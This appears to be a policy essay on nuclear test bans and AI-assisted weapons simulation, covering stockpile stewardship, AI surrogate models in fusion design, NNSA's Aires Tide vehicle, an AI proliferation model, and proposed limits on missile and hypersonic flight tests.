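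Schneider also says that the country now has its least experienced warhead designers since the late 1940s. The decline began early. *Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994), a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, counted 29 designers of the main nuclear parts at Livermore, down from 50 five years before, and 26 at Los Alamos, the other design laboratory. Miller agrees that the skills needed for major changes have atrophied. But designers can lose these skills whenever a country stops ordering new warheads, and the National Academies thought the lack of orders was a bigger obstacle to recruiting and keeping staff than the end of testing.

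Part of the disagreement is about what kind of test to resume. Miller dismisses hydronuclear experiments, which have tiny yields, because other experiments provide more information for the money. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) focuses more on tests of hundreds of tons, which the United States accuses China of preparing. He cites a 1995 JASON study that found tests below 500 tons could show whether a critical step in a warhead's first stage works. Miller says that test data becomes more valuable as yield rises, so his objection to hydronuclear experiments does not answer this argument. The United States might still not need such tests, because it already has extensive data on the warheads it keeps.

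Schneider claims that a year's operating budget for NIF could pay for enough tests to assure the whole stockpile. Miller puts that budget at about $400 million and the 1985 testing budget at $548 million, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. Comparing the two is not quite fair, since Schneider wants fewer tests than the United States held in 1985. But even one test would require long preparation. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre, notes that the Biden administration aimed only to be able to test within 36 months of a decision.

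Schneider calls the annual certification a "quasi-political exercise". Another speaker, the former Pentagon official Franklin Miller, partly supported him, recalling that in the 1990s the laboratory directors favoured allowing extremely small tests until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened to cut their budgets. If this account is right, political pressure can change the directors' advice. Today, however, the president wants tests and the directors still say they are unnecessary. Franklin Miller also opposes testing for now, because he trusts their annual assessments.

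### Does simulation defeat the purpose of the ban?

Stewart Prager, a retired Princeton physics professor, and Denisse Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, think that simulation works too well. In *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026), they call stewardship a "test-ban work-around". They argue that the 1996 treaty was meant to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons by limiting what states learn from tests, and that the United States violates its spirit by learning more from laboratory science than it did from explosions.

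By Prager and Córdova Carrizales's figures, the American programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers, and funding for its research and technology rose from $2 billion in 2019 to $4.2 billion in the budget request for 2026. Its purpose has also changed. The Energy Department's 1994 *Stockpile stewardship program strategy*, which they quote, described an arsenal in which "No new weapons are being designed." In 2018 the Pentagon rejected a rigid policy of no new nuclear capabilities, and the programme now aims to define warheads for future threats.

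Prager and Córdova Carrizales also expect other countries to respond. Russia, France, Britain and China have similar programmes, and satellite images show China building a laser fusion facility whose experimental bay is about 50 percent larger than NIF's. Countries without such programmes may try to catch up in other ways. They therefore think the world would be safest if the United States gave up both testing and most of this research. They would accept slightly less certainty that American warheads would work, because no enemy would gamble on thousands of them failing.

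Drell and colleagues had warned of this reaction in 1994. They endorsed stewardship but feared that other nations would see it as an attempt to develop "ever more sophisticated nuclear weapons". They thought less technologically advanced countries would be especially suspicious, because those countries were less able to judge how much the lack of tests held designers back. They recommended running the programme with restraint, declassifying as much of it as possible and inviting foreign scientists to collaborate.

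Openness might have reduced the suspicion, but it would not have satisfied Prager and Córdova Carrizales, who object to the research itself. Their proposal to end simulation has two weaknesses. Drell and colleagues concluded that the nuclear powers could accept a test ban only if they could still find and correct faults in their weapons. Without stewardship, the United States might have refused the ban altogether, and the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 partly because it doubted the programme. An end to simulation would also be very hard to verify, since outsiders can detect most explosions but not a calculation.

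### The tested design space

Schneider thinks simulation is too weak to replace tests, while Prager and Córdova Carrizales think it is so strong that it undermines the ban. Each side is partly right, because a simulation's quality depends on what the designer is trying to predict.

The tested design space is the range of warhead designs close enough to past tests for simulation to be trusted. Designers can work inside it without new tests, but outside it they are partly guessing. Similarly, an engineer who has measured a car's braking distance at many speeds between 30 and 100 kilometres an hour can calculate it reliably at 75. At 300, the brakes may overheat, an effect too small to notice in the original measurements, so a formula that fitted every measurement may be badly wrong.

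In 2002, the National Academies concluded that without nuclear tests, replacement parts had to stay within the range covered by earlier tests. The laboratories could put a tested nuclear assembly into an entirely new missile or bomb if the new surroundings did not disturb it too much, but they could not certify a new nuclear design as confidently as existing warheads.

The size of this space depends on the number, variety and quality of a country's tests. According to Prager and Córdova Carrizales, the United States has held 1,030 tests, Russia 715, France 210, and Britain and China 45 each. No other country has reached ten. The United States also recorded its tests with better instruments than China or Russia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*. From the late 1960s, U.S. laboratories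 tested variations in materials and manufacturing to find the limits of their designs.

Even the American test record has gaps. Scheber points out that most tests explored new ideas, and that the laboratories had no chance before the halt to design tests for checking today's simulation codes. France used its last test series to prepare for simulation. That may be why it has since fielded new warheads and the United States has not, although France conducted only a fifth as many tests. A treaty that gives states time for a final series therefore also lets them widen the range in which simulation works.

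China's 45 tests covered a much narrower range of designs. It can probably maintain the designs it tested and put them on new missiles, but it has less evidence for judging whether a much smaller or lighter warhead would work. CISAC expects that China could use renewed testing to develop such warheads. Faster computers and a larger laser would improve China's understanding of materials, but they would not show how a complete warhead behaves. Schneider cites a 1999 congressional report that China stole a great deal of American design information. If so, China may know of designs that work without having the measurements needed to check its own codes against them. Britain has also conducted only 45 tests, but it can draw on American help.

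Simulation helps least in countries that have run only a handful of tests, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea. With so few results, their scientists can adjust a code to match all of them and still not know whether its physics is right. American designers had this difficulty within a single family of designs, even with hundreds of tests. A country with six tests can copy the devices that worked, but has little basis for predicting how a more advanced design would perform.

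### How much of the brake simulation had removed

The public evidence supports only rough estimates of how far simulation and laboratory experiments could replace nuclear tests before modern AI.

| Task | 1,030 tests (United States) | 45 tests (China) | Fewer than ten (India, Pakistan, North Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain a tested warhead | Almost completely | Probably almost completely | Largely, by copying it closely |
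| Put a tested warhead on a new missile | Almost completely | Largely | Partly |
| Field a new design close to past tests | Largely, with less confidence | Partly | Very little |
| Field a design based on an untested principle | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Hardly at all |

For the United States, simulation had therefore removed most of the limits that a test ban placed on maintaining and modifying warheads, and some of the limits on new designs similar to old ones. It had done little to make radically different weapons possible. A ban still slowed countries with short test records much more, so better simulation made it more effective at preserving the lead of experienced states.

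This did not make American warhead development fast. Miller recalls that in the 1970s, when a new design failed its test, his team developed, built and successfully tested a different one in about four months. The next new American warhead will take well over a decade. Miller mainly blames the factories, which cannot produce parts quickly or handle several problems at once, but also slow organisation. JASON had warned in 1995 that stewardship would need a substantial industrial base as well as scientists. Building is now the long step in the formula for generation time, so replacing more tests with simulation would not by itself shorten the total much.

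More computing power has not let designers move far beyond tested designs either. Computers became far more powerful between the National Academies' report and Miller's assessment, yet according to both, confidence in a design still depends on its similarity to those already tested. The main change is that the laboratories now seem willing to certify designs that differ in some details. Computers have helped them learn more from old test data, but the United States has gathered no new data from a nuclear explosion since 1992.

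## What AI changes in simulation and weapon design

AI lets designers use their existing data and codes faster and workshops turn designs into hardware faster, but it supplies no new nuclear test data. The weapons laboratories keep their warhead work secret, so the published evidence comes mostly from laser fusion, which involves some of the same physics, and from one flight-test vehicle.

### Faster predictions and automated search

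*Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Fernández-Godino and colleagues, 2025) describes a surrogate model trained on many runs of the team's physics code to simulate the fuel capsules that NIF's lasers crush. The code takes about five minutes per run, while the surrogate takes about two millionths of a second, about 150 million times faster.

That figure excludes the computing time needed for training. For a study with five design parameters, the team typically needs about 3,000 runs of the code, which take 250 hours one after another, plus about an hour to train the surrogate. For a designer who wants to compare only 500 capsules, running the code is faster. Comparing a million would take nine and a half years with the code but two seconds with the trained surrogate. A supercomputer can run many simulations at once, so the code would take much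 less time in practice.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, a plan for NNSA's simulation programme, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) report a more modest speedup from surrogate models, which run up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation with a limited loss of accuracy. They expect these models to let designers explore options that used to take too much computing time.

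Fast predictions make automated search practical. In the capsule study, an AI agent tried 20 designs on the surrogate, looked at the graphs, and chose the next 20. By the ninth round, after about 180 designs, every new design exceeded the threshold for ignition, the point at which the fuel burns on its own. Users could state their goals in ordinary English. But these results were only simulated, and Shachar and colleagues say that a real experiment would require calibrating the model against measurements and estimating its errors.

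Academic physicists publish similar methods. A common problem in fusion design is that simulations treating the implosion as a perfect sphere take little computing time but are optimistic, because they leave out the instabilities that can ruin it. In *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025), Crilly, Moloney and colleagues trained a group of neural networks on many such simulations together with more computationally demanding two-dimensional ones, and used the networks to find designs for a small laser of 25 kilojoules. They then scaled the designs up to 2 megajoules and confirmed in two-dimensional simulations that these would release far more energy than they absorbed.

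AI agents can also do much of the routine work around a simulation. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing*, Menon, Jekel and colleagues (2026) used separate agents to prepare the geometry, submit runs to the supercomputer, and analyse results to choose the next designs. The agents managed a campaign of 1,800 runs on a fluid instability that can spoil fusion experiments. A person still set the objective, the variables and their limits. The agents mostly save labour, since scientists otherwise write scripts to launch and monitor each batch.

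AI could also speed up manufacturing and inspection. Ahrens and colleagues call the production and certification of weapon parts one of the longest tasks in the nuclear complex. They propose using AI to screen parts for defects, much as it screens medical images. A 3D printer can also measure a part while building it, and software can use the measurements to adjust the next part.

### Why trained models are weakest outside old tests

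A surrogate trained on a simulation can run much faster than the simulation, but it inherits the simulation's mistakes and can add its own. Ahrens and colleagues note that accurate models typically need tens of thousands to millions of training examples, while the United States has conducted only 1,030 nuclear tests, few of them closely alike. Designers therefore have to train mainly on simulated data. Until researchers find better ways to establish trust in AI, the strategy restricts its use in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions or work that a human checks.

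Automated search makes this weakness worse because it selects the designs with the best predictions, including any that the surrogate overrates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every candidate's true score is 100 and that the surrogate's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 5. The highest predicted score would be about 108 among 10 candidates, 116 among 1,000, and 124 among a million. A larger search would raise the predicted score without finding a better design. Training several networks, as Crilly and colleagues did, gives some protection because the networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, but it cannot reveal an error that all of them learned from the same code.

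Physicists' predictions about laser fusion were first too optimistic and then too pessimistic, even though they had powerful computers and could run experiments. According to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), they had predicted ignition with about 1 megajoule of laser energy, but NIF delivered nearly twice that and did not reach it. By mid-2022, estimates had risen to 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model. NIF achieved ignition that December with about 2 megajoules.

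An AI model eventually did better. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says its researchers used one to predict the successful shot days before it happened. By then they had years of results from the same machine, so the new shot was fairly close to earlier ones. This supports using AI near the edge of past experience, but it is weak evidence that AI would work for designs far beyond that.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 essay, argues that machine learning cannot create new facts and that people can recognise bad outputs only if they have something real to compare them with. The essay is right about data but understates what search can do. Many known physical laws have consequences that nobody has fully worked out, and Shachar and colleagues cite earlier work in which machine learning found fusion design ideas that were not obvious to people. A search could also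 find an unexpected weapon design within the tested design space, and designers would have good reason to trust it.

New experiments without a nuclear explosion could supply some of the missing facts. Brad Wallin, who runs Livermore's weapons programme, told SIGNAL Media's *The LLNL Recruits Emerging Technologies for Nuclear Missile Modernization* that the laboratory plans to raise NIF's laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. He expects this 18 percent rise to increase the fusion energy released five- or sixfold, which would let scientists test materials under more extreme conditions. The 1996 test ban permits such experiments, and AI could make them more valuable by helping to choose them, for example by picking those on which several surrogates disagree most. But the experiments measure materials and small processes, so designers would still have to calculate how everything behaves together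 in a warhead.

### Aires Tide

The main public demonstration of AI in the nuclear weapons complex is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone-shaped vehicle that carries instruments instead of a warhead. It is designed to measure the heat and vibration a weapon would experience on the way to its target. The three weapons laboratories developed it with the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear parts.

Engineers gave the vehicle's specifications to a commercial AI model on a classified computer, and it produced thousands of options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's largest supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the AI then refined the design in several rounds, and people made the final choice. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that the AI could run the simulation tools itself, compare the results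 and present a range of options. Engineers usually spend most of their time setting up such runs.

A large 3D printer then made the body in less than six days, as seven nested pieces of heat-resistant nickel alloy. In May 2026 the team dropped two vehicles from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah and recovered one.

In June, NNSA (2026) announced that its team had developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives the same cost figure but a development time of five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Those five months ended in March, before the balloon drops in May. Counting from October 2025 to the drops gives more than seven months, which is roughly three times faster if the usual two years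 also include such a test.

No independent body is publicly known to have checked these figures. Turner said the laboratory had data on comparable projects, and trade publications such as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) attributed the claims to the agency. The comparison also combines several changes, and printing the pieces together saved time and money whether or not AI designed them. To measure AI's contribution, a second team would have to design the same vehicle for the same printer without AI. The count also leaves out the earlier work of an industry team that spent most of a year installing the AI model on a Los Alamos supercomputer.

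The drops tested less than NNSA's announcement suggests. NNSA reported two successful flight tests without mentioning the vehicles' size, but Sandia describes a half-scale version and SIGNAL Media calls both vehicles smaller. An object falling from 32,000 feet cannot exceed about 440 metres a second, even without air resistance. A long-range missile's warhead enters the atmosphere at around 7 kilometres a second, so each kilogram of it carries about 250 times as much kinetic energy. The drops could check stability, sensors and vibration, but not whether the vehicle survives the heat of re-entry, which is one of the things the vehicle is meant to measure. Sandia calls the vehicle a concept demonstrator not intended for production.

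Aires Tide still needed a flight test after wind tunnel tests. A nuclear test ban does not restrict testing of any of its parts. The result therefore supports claims about faster work on missile bodies and casings more strongly than claims about warheads.

### The Genesis Mission and the case for fielding weapons quickly

NNSA presents Aires Tide as the first result of the Genesis Mission. Work on the vehicle began about a month before Trump launched the mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Genesis links the Energy Department's 17 laboratories, their supercomputers and their data with AI systems from industry. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

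AI is meant to improve nuclear warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production, according to NNSA's head, Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency has approved its first cloud service for secret nuclear weapons data. Los Alamos is due to receive two more supercomputers in 2027 and 2028. Williams expects these machines, which have not yet been built, to cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes", according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Wallin said his laboratory was only beginning to explore AI on El Capitan, which is about 20 times faster than its predecessor. The computer's main benefit so far is faster three-dimensional simulation by conventional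 methods.

In September 2026 Williams argued in War on the Rocks that the United States should be able to field new nuclear weapons quickly. He wants to speed up the planned warheads and devise additional "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons" soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He thinks this would not start an arms race, because rivals would gain little from introducing novel weapons if the United States could quickly build a weapon for any new situation.

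Britain was known to be ready to overtake any rival, but France still launched its steam battleship in 1850. Rivals may also read such preparations as a plan to introduce new weapons first, especially when the official in charge says he wants weapons beyond the current programme. Prager and Córdova Carrizales expect other countries to answer simulation programmes with their own, and a faster programme gives them more reason to do so. Williams's argument works better if the United States keeps the ability in reserve, as Britain generally did, but he proposes using it.

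AI is also unlikely to deliver such speed soon. Wallin explained that new warheads take much longer than they did during the Cold War because the country invested in scientific tools and neglected production. Factories can print an Aires Tide from metal powder in days, but AI does not replace the plants that handle plutonium.

### Who gains?

States with large test records can check surrogate models against more real results, so they can trust a wider range of AI-generated designs. For the United States, AI mainly speeds up design work and increases the number of options, since older simulations already allowed it to maintain and modify its warheads.

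China, with 45 tests, can train surrogates just as fast, and many of the methods are public. But designers cannot use a surrogate to check whether the underlying simulation code is wrong in conditions China never tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have even fewer test results to check against. AI may therefore widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced nuclear states, unless it also helps the inexperienced ones steal or reconstruct other countries' data.

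AI's effect on new nuclear weapons programmes is harder to judge. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could replace some of the expertise a programme needs, help design equipment for producing nuclear material and, combined with 3D printing, make export controls easier to avoid. They add that simulation may let new programmes avoid tests that others could detect. They expect detection to improve more slowly, because it depends on governments and usually advances after a crisis.

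The model gives detectors a starting score of 50 and states trying to hide a weapons programme a starting score of 20. The hiders' score grows at one of three assumed speeds, up to a ceiling of 120, while the detectors' score rises in two small steps. The table shows the chance that at least one hidden programme succeeds within ten years. The dates when hiders overtake detectors in the two faster cases follow from the model's equations.

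| Assumed AI progress | Hiders' score first doubles every | Hiders overtake detectors after | Chance, steady number of attempts | Chance, more attempts as hiding gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | 16% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 30% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 76% |

The results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Once hiders are ahead, the model soon reduces the chance of detection to 10 percent, so the risk depends mostly on how early they pull ahead. Allison and Herzog also assume one attempt every 20 years. At that rate, the chance of an undetected attempt over ten years would be only 36 percent even if hiders pulled ahead immediately. To reach 76 percent, they also assume that states would try up to four times as often.

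The paper's three growth rates come from the spread of earlier technologies and from general progress in computing and AI, not from measurements of how much AI helps people build a bomb. In one check, the paper reports that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest case, but its equations give a reduction of only about 6 percent.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure discussion, not as a forecast. It helps explain, for example, why early investment in detection matters more than late investment, but it is not evidence that AI has made proliferation easier. They note that there is little systematic research on the subject, and they cite Alexander Montgomery's contrary argument that states often struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so common that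 states will have people who can use it.

Even if they are right, AI would not greatly weaken the test ban's effect on a first crude bomb, because a state can build one without testing, as South Africa did. The main obstacle for a newcomer has been obtaining enough uranium or plutonium, and the facilities that produce them are often visible. AI could do more damage by making these materials easier to obtain than by replacing tests.

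### Do test limits lose or gain value?

One argument is that AI weakens test limits because simulation can replace the forbidden tests. The opposing argument is that AI strengthens them, because faster design leaves testing as the slowest step in developing each new generation of weapons.

For nuclear warheads, AI helps mainly with designs close to past tests, where it lets experienced states examine more options with the same data. But simulation had already removed most of the test ban's effect on these designs, and much of the time needed to make a new warhead is now spent at the production plants. For designs farther from past tests, AI produces more candidates but no way to check them. A ban on explosive tests therefore remains valuable against radically new warheads, and might become more so, because an automated search is especially likely to propose designs whose performance its model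 overestimates.

The second claim is stronger for weapons that engineers can test openly, such as missiles. Turner's team started with thousands of options and made two flights. Williams wrote that the laboratories depend on the armed services' crowded test schedule, and he described Aires Tide as a practical answer to that bottleneck. He puts the usual cost of a test vehicle at $1–2 million and thinks the new approach could cut the cost of each flight test perhaps tenfold. The technology that speeds up design can also make testing cheaper and more frequent where no legal limit applies. A cap on the number of flights would prevent designers from using the savings to fly more tests, so it would hold back a fast designer more than a slow one.

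Under a cap on flight tests, engineers would try to learn more from each permitted flight, and from wind tunnels and small-scale drops if the cap did not count them. How much they could learn that way depends on how well simulation predicts flight. NNSA plans to use the measurements from Dugway to improve future systems. If those measurements closely match the predictions made beforehand on El Capitan, designers will have a reason to fly less, and a cap on similar drops would hinder them less. A match would still leave predictions of re-entry heating untested, because neither vehicle fell fast enough to produce that heat.

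## Choosing test limits for weapons developed with AI

A cap on flight tests can slow a weapon only if the weapon has to fly before anyone trusts it and other countries can count the flights. The history of test limits suggests five questions for anyone who drafts or judges a new one:

- Does the weapon need the test? The American F-15 missile had to hit an object in space to prove itself, whereas a jammer needs no destructive test.
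- Can other countries see it? Seismic stations usually notice a nuclear explosion of a few hundred tons, but not a hydronuclear experiment.
- Can they tell it from activity that stays legal? A satellite that approaches another may be inspecting it or rehearsing an attack.
- Can simulation replace it? For American warheads it largely has, as long as the design stays close to past tests.
- Whom does the limit leave ahead? A state that has finished its tests has a reason to sign, and a state that has not has a reason to refuse.

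The table applies these questions to six kinds of weapon. The answers are rough judgements about tests in peacetime.

| Weapon | Needs the test? | Visible to others? | Distinct from legal activity? | Replaceable by simulation? | Who would be ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though space launches look similar | Partly | United States and Russia |
| Hypersonic missiles | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Less than for ballistic missiles | Probably China and Russia |
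| Drones with autonomous targeting | Yes, many times | The flight, but not the software | No | Partly | Ukraine and Russia, through combat |
| Swarms | Yes | Large outdoor flights | Hardly | Partly | Unclear |
| Directed-energy weapons | Yes | Rarely | Hardly | Partly | Unclear |
| Cyber weapons | Yes | No | No | Almost completely | Unclear |

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each following its own operator. Outsiders may notice a hundred drones in the air, but that doesn't show that the flight is a weapons test, since entertainment companies fly larger groups in light shows. A swarm's military value depends on how it performs when some drones crash or an enemy jams their radios, and a distant observer learns little about that.

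A laser weapon has to hold its beam on one spot until the target fails. Dust, fog and turbulent air weaken the beam, so engineers need to test the weapon outdoors. They can do this on an ordinary firing range, using a drone or a steel plate as the target, and foreign satellites would be unlikely to detect the tests. Firing at a satellite would be an exception, because the satellite's owner might detect the light.

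Cyber weapons are the least suited to a test limit. Attackers can try them on a private copy of the target's network, and companies legitimately attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Attackers also have a strong reason to hide their tests, because a target that learns of the flaw a weapon exploits can repair it.

### Visible flights and hidden software

Infrared satellites can detect the launch of a long-range missile test and radars can follow the missile's path, so other countries can count the tests and judge roughly what each one achieved. If engineers change the missile substantially, they have to fly it again.

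A drone's ability to choose its own targets lies mostly in its software, which engineers can test against recorded video on a private server thousands of times a night. When they fly the drone, an observer sees the same aircraft whether a person or a program picks the target. Even an inspector who took it apart would learn only what software it had that day, and a later update could add autonomous targeting to drones already in service.

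War makes a test limit even harder to apply. The campaign group Greenpeace (2025) describes Russia's strikes on Ukraine as a "battlefield proving ground" for its missiles. In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro, and Putin called the strike a test in combat conditions. Ukraine also tests new weapons in battle. In July 2025 Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, invited foreign companies to send weapons for soldiers to use at the front and give feedback on.

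Ukraine has good reason to want drones that can finish an attack on their own, because a remotely controlled drone is of little use once it loses its link. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) reports that SpaceX has intermittently restricted Starshield, a military satellite system that Ukraine uses for its drones.

A test limit has to specify whether combat counts as testing. If it counts, a government at war will probably leave the agreement; otherwise, countries at war will keep learning from combat while the others keep to the limit. Limits on missile tests have the same problem, but other countries can at least count the launches.

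### Cold War proposals to limit missile flights

In 1969 the United States was flight-testing missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs). That summer Senator Edward Brooke and more than forty colleagues proposed a mutual halt to testing and deploying them. Senator Edmund Muskie argued in the Congressional Record that each country could monitor a halt in testing on its own. Once the missiles were in service, only detailed inspections could show how many warheads each one carried.

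The director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suggested suspending the tests if the Soviet Union stopped starting new launchers. General Earle Wheeler, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed this. Wheeler (1969), in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, gave these reasons among others:

- The halt would also stop routine tests of the Polaris A3, the main American submarine missile, and so reduce confidence in it.
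- The Soviet Union might test in ways that American sensors would miss.
- A halt early in the talks would give the Soviet Union an advantage and a reason to delay a full agreement.
- The Soviet Union had ended the nuclear moratorium without warning in 1961.

Wheeler and Muskie agreed that outsiders could hardly count the warheads inside deployed missiles. Muskie therefore wanted to stop the tests quickly, while Wheeler distrusted any halt for the same reason. Wheeler's point about Polaris was sound, but a small quota of routine flights would have addressed it.

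The United States went ahead with MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of Nixon and Kissinger's nuclear policy, judges the decision self-defeating because the two men misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. Potter (1977) disputed the common belief that a verifiable ban had been possible only before the American tests were complete. His view gets some support from SALT II, which later based its warhead limits on the numbers each country had flight-tested.

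In 1977 Carter proposed a freeze on new types of intercontinental missile, a cap of six test flights of such missiles a year, and a limit on medium-range tests (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977). SALT II later allowed a country up to 25 launches to settle a new missile's dimensions. Under Carter's cap, 25 launches would have taken more than four years, even if the country tested no other intercontinental missile in that time.

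The Soviet Union rejected the whole package. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), Soviet leaders thought it contradicted what they had agreed with President Ford at Vladivostok in 1974. Carter thought the change was too radical for them to consider at once. Neither explanation is about test flights, so Moscow might have accepted a cap on them without the rest of the package.

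The National Academies trace the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s to a 1980 memorandum by Randall Forsberg, who ran a disarmament institute in Massachusetts. She called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a "false answer". The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) answered doubts about cheating by arguing that extra weapons add little when each side can already survive an attack and retaliate. That argument works better for production than for testing, since a country might gain more from a few secret test flights than from a few secret missiles.

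The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* lists another proposal from the 1980s, a ban on any delivery system that had not flown by the day of signing. A date is easier to agree on than a five percent rule for size and weight. But it encourages both sides to fly every prototype before they sign, as governments rushed nuclear tests in 1958. They could also still argue about whether a modified missile counted as new.

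### Gubrud's proposal for hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5). The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes two kinds: gliders that separate from a rocket, and cruise missiles with air-breathing engines. In September 2014 the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a moratorium on testing them, to be followed by a ban. Jeff Schreiner, a US Air Force officer, suggested something similar a month later.

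Gubrud's *Just say no* (2015) argued that nobody could build reliable hypersonic missiles without flying them, and that no country would plan a surprise attack with weapons it had not thoroughly tested. American gliders had failed in 2010 and 2011, and another blew up over its launch pad in 2014. Full tests must also take place in the open air, where other countries can watch. This last point is convincing for a glider on a large rocket, but less so for a small cruise missile launched from an aircraft over the testing country's own territory.

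The most detailed reply came from Sandia, which has developed hypersonic vehicles itself. In *Technical and Programmatic Consequences of a Hypersonic Vehicle Flight Test Ban*, Olguin (2019) agreed that wind tunnels and simulation could not fully reproduce flight. He opposed a ban partly for that reason, and argued that it would also halt work on hypersonic airliners and spacecraft, which depend on military tests. Simulation has improved since then, but the Aires Tide drops were too slow to check its predictions of hypersonic heating.

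The two sides also disagree about whether a treaty could define the forbidden tests. Gubrud suggested a ban on testing any aerodynamic vehicle less than 15 metres long or 2 metres wide that flies faster than 1 kilometre a second for more than 100 kilometres. He would exempt space launches, ballistic missiles and their re-entry. The speed limit is a little over Mach 3 at high altitude, so the ban would not cover most existing cruise missiles.

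At Mach 10, or about 3 kilometres a second, a glider covers 100 kilometres in 33 seconds and 3,000 kilometres in almost 17 minutes. Under the distance limit, engineers could test a heat shield for half a minute, but they could not find out whether it survives a long flight.

Zhao (2015), in *Banning Hypersonics*, objected that some ballistic missiles, such as China's DF-21D, already carry warheads that manoeuvre at hypersonic speed, and doubted that anyone could distinguish these warheads from gliders. Gubrud answered that size, speed, propulsion and the distance of hypersonic flight could all help to distinguish them. He seems right that a treaty can separate the two, though designers would then test right up to the limit.

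Zhao's objection about civilian vehicles is stronger. Gubrud wanted to exempt space planes because they are much larger than missiles, but engineers usually fly small prototypes first. A treaty could permit a few flights by small civilian vehicles if the country conducting them announced each one and published its data. Because the data would be public, anyone who used these flights to develop a weapon would also be helping rivals.

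A ban on hypersonic glider tests has become politically harder to agree on since 2015. Nagappa (2015) pointed out that China had flown four glider tests in 18 months, so even a quick negotiation might have finished after the most useful tests. Neither Gubrud in 2015 nor Olguin in 2019 thought any country had such weapons in service. According to BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, Russia has since deployed its Avangard glider and China its DF-17. A ban would now hold back the next generation, but it would also leave Russia and China with gliders that many other countries lack. The National Interest's *Why a Hypersonic Vehicle Flight Test Ban Is Not a Good Idea* argues that a country whose adversaries have these weapons is unlikely to join.

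Gubrud expected the gap between countries to narrow even under a ban, because knowledge would spread through civilian technology. But knowledge of materials and engines does not replace flight tests, so a country with a proven missile would still have the advantage.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) found that hypersonic weapons offer few meaningful advantages over existing missiles. If so, governments would give up little by accepting a ban, but a ban would also do little to slow military technology as a whole. Zhao thought Russia and China wanted the weapons mainly to get past American missile defences. That motive has probably grown stronger. In May 2026 Xi and Putin said Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, threatened strategic stability, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at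 summit* (2026).

A hypersonic test ban might therefore have to be part of a larger bargain. Olguin sketches one in which the United States gives up missile defence, Russia cuts its short-range nuclear weapons, and both stop developing gliders. He presents it only to show how complicated such a treaty would be. Gubrud hoped one country could start with its own moratorium. In a later reply on the Carnegie Endowment's website, Zhao doubted a moratorium would get far without the United States, which had shown little interest in commitments it could not verify.

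### Twenty-four hours' notice

A more modest proposal would leave missile tests legal and ask countries to announce them. At the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026, the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice before launches of long-range ballistic missiles and space rockets. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026) reports that they also asked for the type of missile or rocket, the launch area and the direction of flight, and for warnings to ships and aircraft near the impact area.

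The call followed a July test in which a Chinese submarine fired a missile into the South Pacific. China had told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea about the test only a few hours before. China rejected the August statement, and North Korea fired a ballistic missile hours after it came out.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement with 140 participants, also calls for notice of launches. Russia takes part, but China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan do not. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France signed the August statement.

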